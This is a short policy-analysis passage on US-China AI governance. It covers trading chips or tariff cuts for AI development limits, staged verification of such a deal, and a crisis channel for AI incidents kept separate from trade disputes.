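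Linking AI limits to trade can also help, because chips or lower tariffs could give China a reason to accept limits that would otherwise just leave it behind. Rhodium Group describes the opposite view among American supporters of tight controls, who think the United States can risk slowing its own laboratories only if it also slows China. A deal that offered chips in return for restraint would therefore remove the condition that, in their view, makes American restraint an acceptable risk. They would be more likely to accept the deal if the chips came in stages, after inspectors had confirmed each step.

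The incident channel does not need to wait for any of this. Each government would want a warning about a model attacking its power grid without being offered anything in return, so they could keep the channel out of trade talks and promise to staff it during disputes. The Shenzhen meeting is slightly encouraging because Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety only days after the United States had tightened its rules on rented chips.
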